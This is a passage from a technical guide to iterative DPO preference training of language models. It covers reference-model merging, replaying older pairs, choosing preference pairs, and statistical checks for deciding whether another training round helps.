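$$\theta^* = \sum_t a_t\,\theta_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{w_t}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

The second formula, the softmax, turns any set of numbers *w* into positive weights that add up to one. If the numbers for three models are 0, 0.4 and 0.9, the weights are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. Training freezes the models and adjusts only these numbers, to minimise

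$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)\Big) + \lambda \sum_t a_t \log a_t$$

The first term favours a merged model that gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The second term is −λ times the entropy of the weights, where λ is a constant and the entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. The entropy is zero if one model has all the weight, 1.03 for the weights above and 1.10 for three equal weights. Without this term, the weight tended to concentrate on a single model. The final win rate against the supervised model was 63.0% with λ at 0, 68.4% at 0.1 and 64.8% at 0.5, where the weights were nearly equal.

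Fu and Xue ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, using 12,000 prompts about helpfulness. They scored the policy's new responses with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and then flipped 10% of the labels at random. Ordinary iterative DPO, which uses the latest policy as the reference, reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% in the second round but fell to 23.4% in the third. The third-round win rate was 31.6% when the reference was an equal average of past models, and 38.8% when the average used learned weights.

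The next table gives plain win rates against the supervised model for different shares of flipped labels. Both methods have the same first round.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Iterative DPO, round 2 | Iterative DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 2 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
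| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

Merging gained 6.9 points in the third round even when no labels were flipped, so its benefit cannot come only from resisting random label errors, the purpose Fu and Xue give for it. When 50% of the labels were flipped, they carried no information, and merging could not add any.

The result is promising, but it comes from one small model, one set of prompts and three rounds, with a single reward model labelling all the new pairs. The experiment also tested only random label flips, not a consistent bias such as a preference for long answers, which every past model would share. The most useful addition would be a comparison with the original supervised model as a fixed reference, which would also have limited the drift without any merging. Without that comparison, the experiment is better evidence against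 relying on the latest policy alone than for learned weights in particular.

### Replaying older pairs

Trainers can also steady a new round by mixing in pairs from an earlier one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, do this in a method called DICE, which also uses the policy's implicit reward as the judge. It starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO on an outside dataset. Each further round goes as follows:

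1. The latest policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. Each response's score is β times the log-ratio between the latest policy and the one before it, minus a penalty for length.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair.
4. Trainers mix the new pairs with pairs from the original dataset, half and half.
5. DPO trains the latest policy on the mixture, with that same policy as the reference.

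The implicit reward records what the previous round changed. If the new labels followed these rewards exactly under the Bradley–Terry model, the best next policy would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}$$

The new round would repeat the previous round's step. If that step had separated two log-ratios by 10, the new round would add another 10 to the gap, whether or not the first separation was justified. The older pairs bring back labels that don't depend on the policy itself.

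The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 over two rounds. Zephyr 7B started at 12.7 and Llama 3 8B at 18.2.

| Method | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama, round 1 | Llama, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pairs only, fixed reference | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Old pairs only, refreshed reference | 13.4 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| New pairs, scored with a judging prompt | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
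| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Training again on only the old pairs ruined Zephyr with either reference, so the choice of reference could not make up for stale data.

In the first round, the length penalty raised Zephyr's win rate much more than replay did. Without it, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues set the penalty so that the average lengths were about equal, which raised the win rate from 13.3% to 18.9% with new pairs alone. Adding the old pairs then raised it only to 19.0%. Over two rounds, an equal mix of old and new pairs did best of the five proportions they tried.

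The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. Swamy and colleagues, however, had found that the implicit reward was the least accurate judge of summaries. The difference may come from the task or from the source of the responses being compared. Either way, Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

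### More responses, but not the worst one

When good and bad responses are hard to find, sampling more of them can help, but sampling too many can lower the trained model's win rate. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as scored by a reward model. The length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

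The rejected response caused the problem. In the next table, the chosen response is always the highest-scoring of 400 responses to a prompt, and the rejected response comes from different points in that prompt's score distribution.

| Rejected response's score | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3 |
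| At the mean | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3 |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4 |

Xiao and colleagues argue that extreme pairs saturate the DPO loss because their scores are so far apart. The loss is computed from the policy's implicit rewards, not the judge's scores, so a wide score gap does not saturate it directly. A simpler explanation is that the worst of 400 responses is often badly broken, so the policy learns to avoid something it hardly ever generates. The training loss was lowest for extreme pairs, which suggests that they were easy to tell apart.

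For a smaller budget, they recommend pairing the highest-scoring of all sampled responses, as the chosen response, with the lowest-scoring of five random ones, as the rejected response. With this rule, more samples generally helped, up to about 100 or 200. The benefit is modest for the extra sampling. Their approach reached 49.1% with 400 responses per prompt, while an earlier team had reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO with five.

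Heavy sampling also doesn't restore much contrast between the chosen and rejected responses in late rounds. In the earlier example of a noisy judge, the best- and worst-scoring of seven responses differed in true quality by only about 0.05. Sampling 400 responses, 57 times as many, would raise the difference to about 0.12.

### Favouring rare good answers

A different approach uses pair selection to keep the policy's responses varied. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, choose a good answer that the policy seldom writes and reject a poor one that it writes often. The method, DivPO, leaves the DPO loss unchanged:

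1. The policy writes a pool of responses, and a judge scores them.
2. A threshold ρ, which works like the one in Meta-Rewarding's length correction, picks out a group near the top of the score range and another near the bottom.
3. The rarest response in the top group becomes the chosen one.
4. The most common response in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

Rarity can mean a low probability under the policy, unusual words, or the verdict of another language model.

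In one experiment, researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. They generated 10,000 people with each version of the model and measured the share of distinct values among the valid outputs, averaged over the three fields. This share was 24.1% before training, 20.4% after offline DPO and 8.5% after online DPO. Online DivPO raised it to 54.1%, with the same quality score as the starting model. The fall under online DPO is direct evidence that training on fresh responses can speed up the loss of variety, because each batch of training data becomes less varied as the policy does.

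In this task every valid answer was equally good. Where answers differed in quality, there was a trade-off between variety and quality. For lists of keywords for a story, a ρ of 30% produced 74.6% more variety than DPO but a quality score 6.4% lower. For full stories written from those keywords, a ρ of 50% gave the most variety but reduced quality below the starting model's.

A response may also be rare because it is strange. *DIVE* (2025), which applies a similar idea to repeated self-improvement, first removes responses whose meaning is far from all the others and then picks a varied set from the rest.

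This is consistent with the finding by Xiao and colleagues about extreme responses. They studied extreme scores, while DivPO selects rare responses from those with good scores. Neither method automatically rejects the worst response. But DivPO was tested only on creative tasks, and variety in the final answer has no value for a maths problem with one right answer.

### Dropping close pairs or training on them differently

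Some teams discard pairs with small score gaps. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep them but train on them with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from widest gap to narrowest, applies DPO to those with a gap of at least 0.5, and then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the rest. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the chosen response without lowering that of a similar rejected one, so it avoids the usual cause of likelihood displacement.

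On UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs fell below the threshold. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator. SelectiveDPO is an earlier method that drops difficult pairs.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |

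MixDPO gained 5 points on AlpacaEval after correcting for length but lost 3.8 on Arena-Hard. It was also very sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, below plain DPO's. At 1.5, the rate was 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also separates out close pairs, but defines them as pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by at most 3, instead of using the judge's scores. Its method, ComPO, first runs DPO on the other pairs. It then makes many small random changes to the model's output layer, checks which ones raise the average log-probability of the chosen responses and lower that of the rejected ones, and combines the results into an update. A change that lowers both probabilities therefore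 does not count as progress.

The table gives length-controlled win rates for four starting models.

| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | Close pairs dropped | Close pairs used by ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.1 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32.6 | 32.9 | 35.8 |

Dropping the pairs made almost no difference, while ComPO added 1 to 3 points. ComPO needs a lot of compute, since each update tests 1,600 or more random changes, and the runs used 30 GPUs. On Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B Instruct fell from 14.4 to 10.5, so ComPO, like MixDPO, can raise the score on one chat benchmark and lower it on another.

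The studies disagree about how harmful close pairs are. Xiao and colleagues got much worse results when they trained only on pairs with narrow gaps, though the trained model was still no worse than the starting model. Chen and colleagues found that removing close pairs from a mixed dataset made little difference. Both results can be true, because a minority of uninformative pairs does little harm when the rest give a clear signal. The studies also measured closeness differently, and two responses that are equally likely under the reference model can differ greatly in quality.

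None of this settles what to do in a late round, when most pairs may be close in score. MixDPO's pairs came from UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses, so fine-tuning on the chosen ones could teach the policy something new. If the policy wrote both responses itself, fine-tuning would mostly reinforce what it already does. A narrow score gap also doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad, so trainers would need to check the chosen response's score before fine-tuning on it.

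## Deciding whether to run another round

Each remedy described so far fixes a particular fault, so trainers need to know which fault they have before running another round. Some faults are visible in the new pairs before training, but others appear only in the trained model. Most measurements are of little use unless trainers can compare them with earlier rounds, so they should choose an outside judge and a few hundred held-out prompts before the first round and keep both unchanged. They should also save every checkpoint, because a round can make the model worse, as the third round did in Fu and Xue's experiment.

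### Checking the new pairs

Trainers should have an outside judge rescore a few hundred pairs, because the scores used to select the pairs exaggerate the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They should record the average gap in the new scores and how often this judge prefers the rejected response.

Trainers should count ties and duplicates before discarding them, because the remaining pairs can look fine even when most prompts no longer produce a usable pair. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) count repetitive outputs and identical outputs to different inputs. They call an output repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats, and they allow such an output as the rejected response but never as the chosen one. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so finding them requires comparing meanings, for example with sentence embeddings.

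Agreement between two judges gives a rough estimate of how accurate the labels are. If each judge picks the better response with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two judges are equally accurate and make errors independently, 82% agreement implies that each is right 90% of the time, 68% implies 80%, and 52% implies only 60%. Judges that share a bias agree more often, so the estimate is too high for them. The test also has to use pairs from the new round. Zhao and colleagues found correlations of 0.87 to 0.88 between the scores of their three strongest judges, but they used a general sample of answers, and scoring those is easier than ordering two nearly equal answers.

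Trainers can test how well length predicts the chosen response by always guessing the longer one. On 1,000 pairs, chance alone would rarely put this guess's accuracy outside 47% to 53%, so 60% would indicate a real association. A formatting-only classifier, like the one Curci and colleagues used, can test whether format also predicts the choice. Longer responses may be chosen because they are better, so trainers should also check whether the outside judge still prefers the chosen response when the two lengths are similar.

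All these figures need breaking down by type of prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' data, both responses scored zero for factual detail in 22.6% of the pairs from Wikipedia, so the model could learn little about detail from those pairs. The combined score used to rank the pairs did not show this.

### Checking the trained model

Length is the easiest thing to check after training. In the self-rewarding run by Wang and colleagues, the average AlpacaEval answer grew over four rounds from 1,324 characters to 1,567, 1,789, 1,865 and 1,882. The fourth round added only 17 characters but raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points, so longer answers probably do not explain that gain.

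Variety of wording is a poor measure of diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3 7B. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.11 for the finished Instruct model, while variety of wording stayed level or rose. DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct version but only 4% in the Think version, which had already lost 62% during supervised fine-tuning.

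Some of this loss of diversity is harmless, because a better model makes a narrower range of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the loss remained, so the model's good answers had become more alike too. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained.

Measuring the entropy of the next-token probabilities takes less compute. *Search-E1* (2026) uses this entropy to decide which checkpoint to pass to the next round of reinforcement learning. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, the diversity of five sampled answers closely tracked entropy as both fell.

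Trainers also need to test the model on tasks that the training prompts do not cover, preferably ones with checkable answers, and to test separately for each unwanted trait. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) explains how to make trait tests reliable. Kaplan first questions the same model twice to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. On questions about whether a model would seek extra resources, two runs typically differed by about 3 points. Kaplan then fine-tunes models on known shares of harmful advice and tests them to find how small a change the test can detect.

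An average over seven traits did not show a change that was clear in two of them. Whether the model reasoned before answering affected the measured result even more. After fine-tuning on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, Qwen3.5 9B gave 30 points fewer acceptable answers with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points fewer with reasoning on, a change within the noise. This was supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, but it is a good reason to test a reasoning model with reasoning both on and off.

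Comparing each round only with the previous one can miss a slow drift. A trait that rises by 4 points per round may never stand out from the noise, yet it will have risen by 20 points after five rounds. Roe and colleagues therefore measured amplification against the seeded model and counted only rises of at least 15 points out of 100.

### How large a gain has to be

Between its second and third rounds, the self-rewarding model's length-controlled win rate rose from 17.00% to 17.54%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. If each were a simple win or loss, the standard error of a 17% win rate would be

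$$\sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{805}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points. (This is an approximation, because the length correction makes the score more than a count of wins.) The rise of 0.54 points is less than half of one standard error and amounts to about four prompts, so it shows little by itself.

If the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be larger still, at 1.9 points. Comparing them on the same prompts reduces it because prompts on which both win or both lose cancel out, so only prompts where their results differ add noise.

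| Prompts won only by the new model | Prompts won only by the old model | Rise (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 48 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this reduction as free because it needs no new data. Even with it, a gain of four prompts is too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Even if only four results changed and all favoured the new model, four tosses of a fair coin all match one time in eight.

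*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for when only the total scores are available: the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. Wang derived the rule from tests with right and wrong answers, so it is only a guide for AlpacaEval. By this rule, a comparison on 805 prompts has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3.7 points (2.8 standard errors). Detecting a rise of 0.54 points with the same probability would take about 38,000 prompts.

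Sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging the results often takes fewer resources. For a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

One flat round is weak evidence of a plateau. The third round was flat, but stopping there would have been a mistake, because the win rate rose by 2.9 points, or 2.2 standard errors, from the second round to the fourth.

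### Higher accuracy with less variety

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) examined problems that can go unnoticed when a score rises. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on four tasks: CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge), GSM8K, the harder MATH problems and MBPP. Each run had five iterations, starting with supervised fine-tuning. The other four used DPO, further supervised fine-tuning or the two in alternation. The latest model generated 50 answers per problem, which the researchers sorted into correct and incorrect using an answer key.

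Accuracy rose with all three methods, then levelled off or slipped after four or five iterations. The table gives the range of largest gains over the first iteration for the three models trained with DPO.

| Task | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 3.7 to 8.4 |
| GSM8K | 4.6 to 9.2 |
| MATH | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| MBPP | 1.8 to 4.6 |

Wu and colleagues then collected the problems that the first Mistral 7B model had failed and later ones solved, and gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training mostly made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce. This is convincing for maths. The CommonsenseQA result is little evidence for it, because each question has five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

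Diversity fell under every method, among both correct and incorrect answers. The researchers measured it by wording, meaning and, for GSM8K, the equations in the solutions. DPO preserved slightly more diversity of meaning than supervised fine-tuning did.

The results on generalisation are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. After training on GSM8K, the models took an algebra test with five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell with supervised fine-tuning and with the alternating method, but rose with DPO. What worsened under DPO was the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels:

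$$\frac{\text{accuracy at level 1} - \text{accuracy at level 5}}{\text{accuracy at level 1}}$$

The gap can widen even when accuracy improves on both easy and hard problems, so it does not establish Wu and colleagues' inference that the model improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. For example, if accuracy rose from 50% to 60% at level 1 and from 10% to 11% at level 5, the gap would widen from 0.80 to 0.82. In a further run with Llama 2 70B and the alternating method, diversity fell again but transfer to harder maths improved.

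One of their findings could help decide whether to use DPO at all. When more than half of the first model's sampled answers were correct, DPO or the alternating method gave the best final accuracy. Below half, supervised fine-tuning on correct answers did better. They call this result preliminary.

### Six rounds with growing repetition

Zhao and colleagues ran up to six rounds of DPO on activation verbalisation, in which a model receives a vector from inside another language model and is trained to write out the text that produced it. In each round, the model wrote eight versions of every text. The reward combined how well each version matched the original's overall gist, a specific detail, and its names and numbers. Each round used the latest model as both the starting point and the reference.

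The table shows two of their runs, both with Qwen3 4B as the writer. The last row for each run is the checkpoint that scored best on validation texts. The overall score is the average of the gist and detail scores.

| Source of the vectors | Stage | Overall score | Repetitive outputs | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before DPO | 0.389 | 1.5% | 29 |
| | Round 1 | 0.472 | 10.8% | 41 |
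| | Round 4 | 0.624 | 36.6% | 48 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Before DPO | 0.411 | 0.5% | 28 |
| | Round 1 | 0.503 | 2.0% | 30 |
| | Round 5 | 0.638 | 30.3% | 49 |

In the Llama run, the first round added 0.083 and the next three added an average of 0.051. Meanwhile, repetition grew until it affected over a third of outputs. Almost no two inputs produced the same output, so the model had not started giving one stock answer to everything.

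Choosing a checkpoint by validation score is better than always keeping the last one, but it only catches problems that the score measures. Here Qwen3 32B supplied most of the training reward and also scored the validation and test texts. None of those scores included a direct penalty for repetition.

A test on unfamiliar clinical summaries showed another drawback. With Llama 3.1 8B as the writer, four rounds raised the score for the patient's main complaint from 0.38 to 0.51, but accuracy on the patient's age fell from 49% to 27%. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as guessing without any text.

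### A learned task or a lost signal

A score can stop rising because the policy has learned the task, or because the preference pairs no longer improve the policy even though it could still get better. The training curve looks the same in both cases. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to improve formal proofs, reports that most of its gains came in the first two or three preference rounds and attributes the later plateau to saturation. But it also describes the later examples as narrower or noisier, so a weakening preference signal could explain the plateau equally well.

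Fresh pairs with a known difference in quality can separate the two explanations:

1. Collect about 200 new prompts. For each, pair a good answer with a copy that contains one planted error, or a correct solution with an incorrect one. Vary the seriousness of the errors, and include some pairs of equally good answers as a control.
2. Have the training judge rank every pair in both orders. This shows how small a difference it can detect.
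3. Have the outside judge compare the policy's own answers with clearly better ones, from an expert or a stronger model. This shows how much the policy still has to learn.

Suppose the judge ranks 95% of the known pairs correctly, but the policy loses 70% of its comparisons with the stronger model. The judge works and the policy has room to improve, so the fault probably lies in the training pairs. If the policy instead wins about half of those comparisons, it has learned the task about as well as the stronger model. If the judge ranks only 60% of the known pairs correctly, its labels are too unreliable to assess the policy. Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, so a high score on the known pairs is weaker evidence about the judge than a low score.

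Trainers can test more directly whether the preference pairs caused the stall by doing a short training run from the stalled checkpoint, with the same settings but with pairs whose difference they know. If the held-out score rises, the old pairs were the problem. If it does not, the model may have reached its limit, or the training settings may be wrong.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. The method makes nearly solved maths problems useful again by starting the model partway through a wrong solution. When progress stopped, the researchers went back to the best checkpoint and collected new wrong solutions from it. The results suggested that replacing the old wrong solutions could restore some of the lost signal.

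### What to change

| Reading | Likely cause | Step to change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside judge finds small gaps, with many ties or near-duplicates | Responses have grown alike | Take rejected responses from an earlier or weaker model |
| Judges disagree, or the training judge misranks known pairs | Judge is too weak | Use a stronger judge, a finer scale or more scores per response |
| Length or format predicts the label | Judge or choice of generators favours a style | Match lengths and mix generators |
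| Plain win rate rises but length-controlled rate does not | Policy is padding its answers | Correct for length when choosing pairs |
| Correct answers become more alike | Policy is concentrating on a few answers | Raise β, stop refreshing the reference fully, or choose rarer good answers |
| Scores fall on tasks outside the training data | Prompts are too narrow or training has gone too far | Broaden the prompts, replay older pairs or train for fewer steps |
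| An unwanted trait grows, such as sycophancy | Chosen and rejected responses differ in that trait | Match the generators on it, or restart from the original weights |
| Repetition rises and chosen responses become less likely | Harmful likelihood displacement | Remove very similar pairs or add a likelihood term |
| Judge works and policy matches much stronger answers | Task is learned | Use harder prompts or stop |
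| All changes are within the noise | Test is too small | Add prompts or average more answers before deciding |

Several measurements often change together. It is best to check the judge first, because its errors can also cause small gaps, longer answers and unwanted traits. Changing one step at a time after that shows which change helped. If two successive rounds bring no clear gain on an adequate test, and training on corrected pairs doesn't help either, it is sensible to stop and use the best saved checkpoint.
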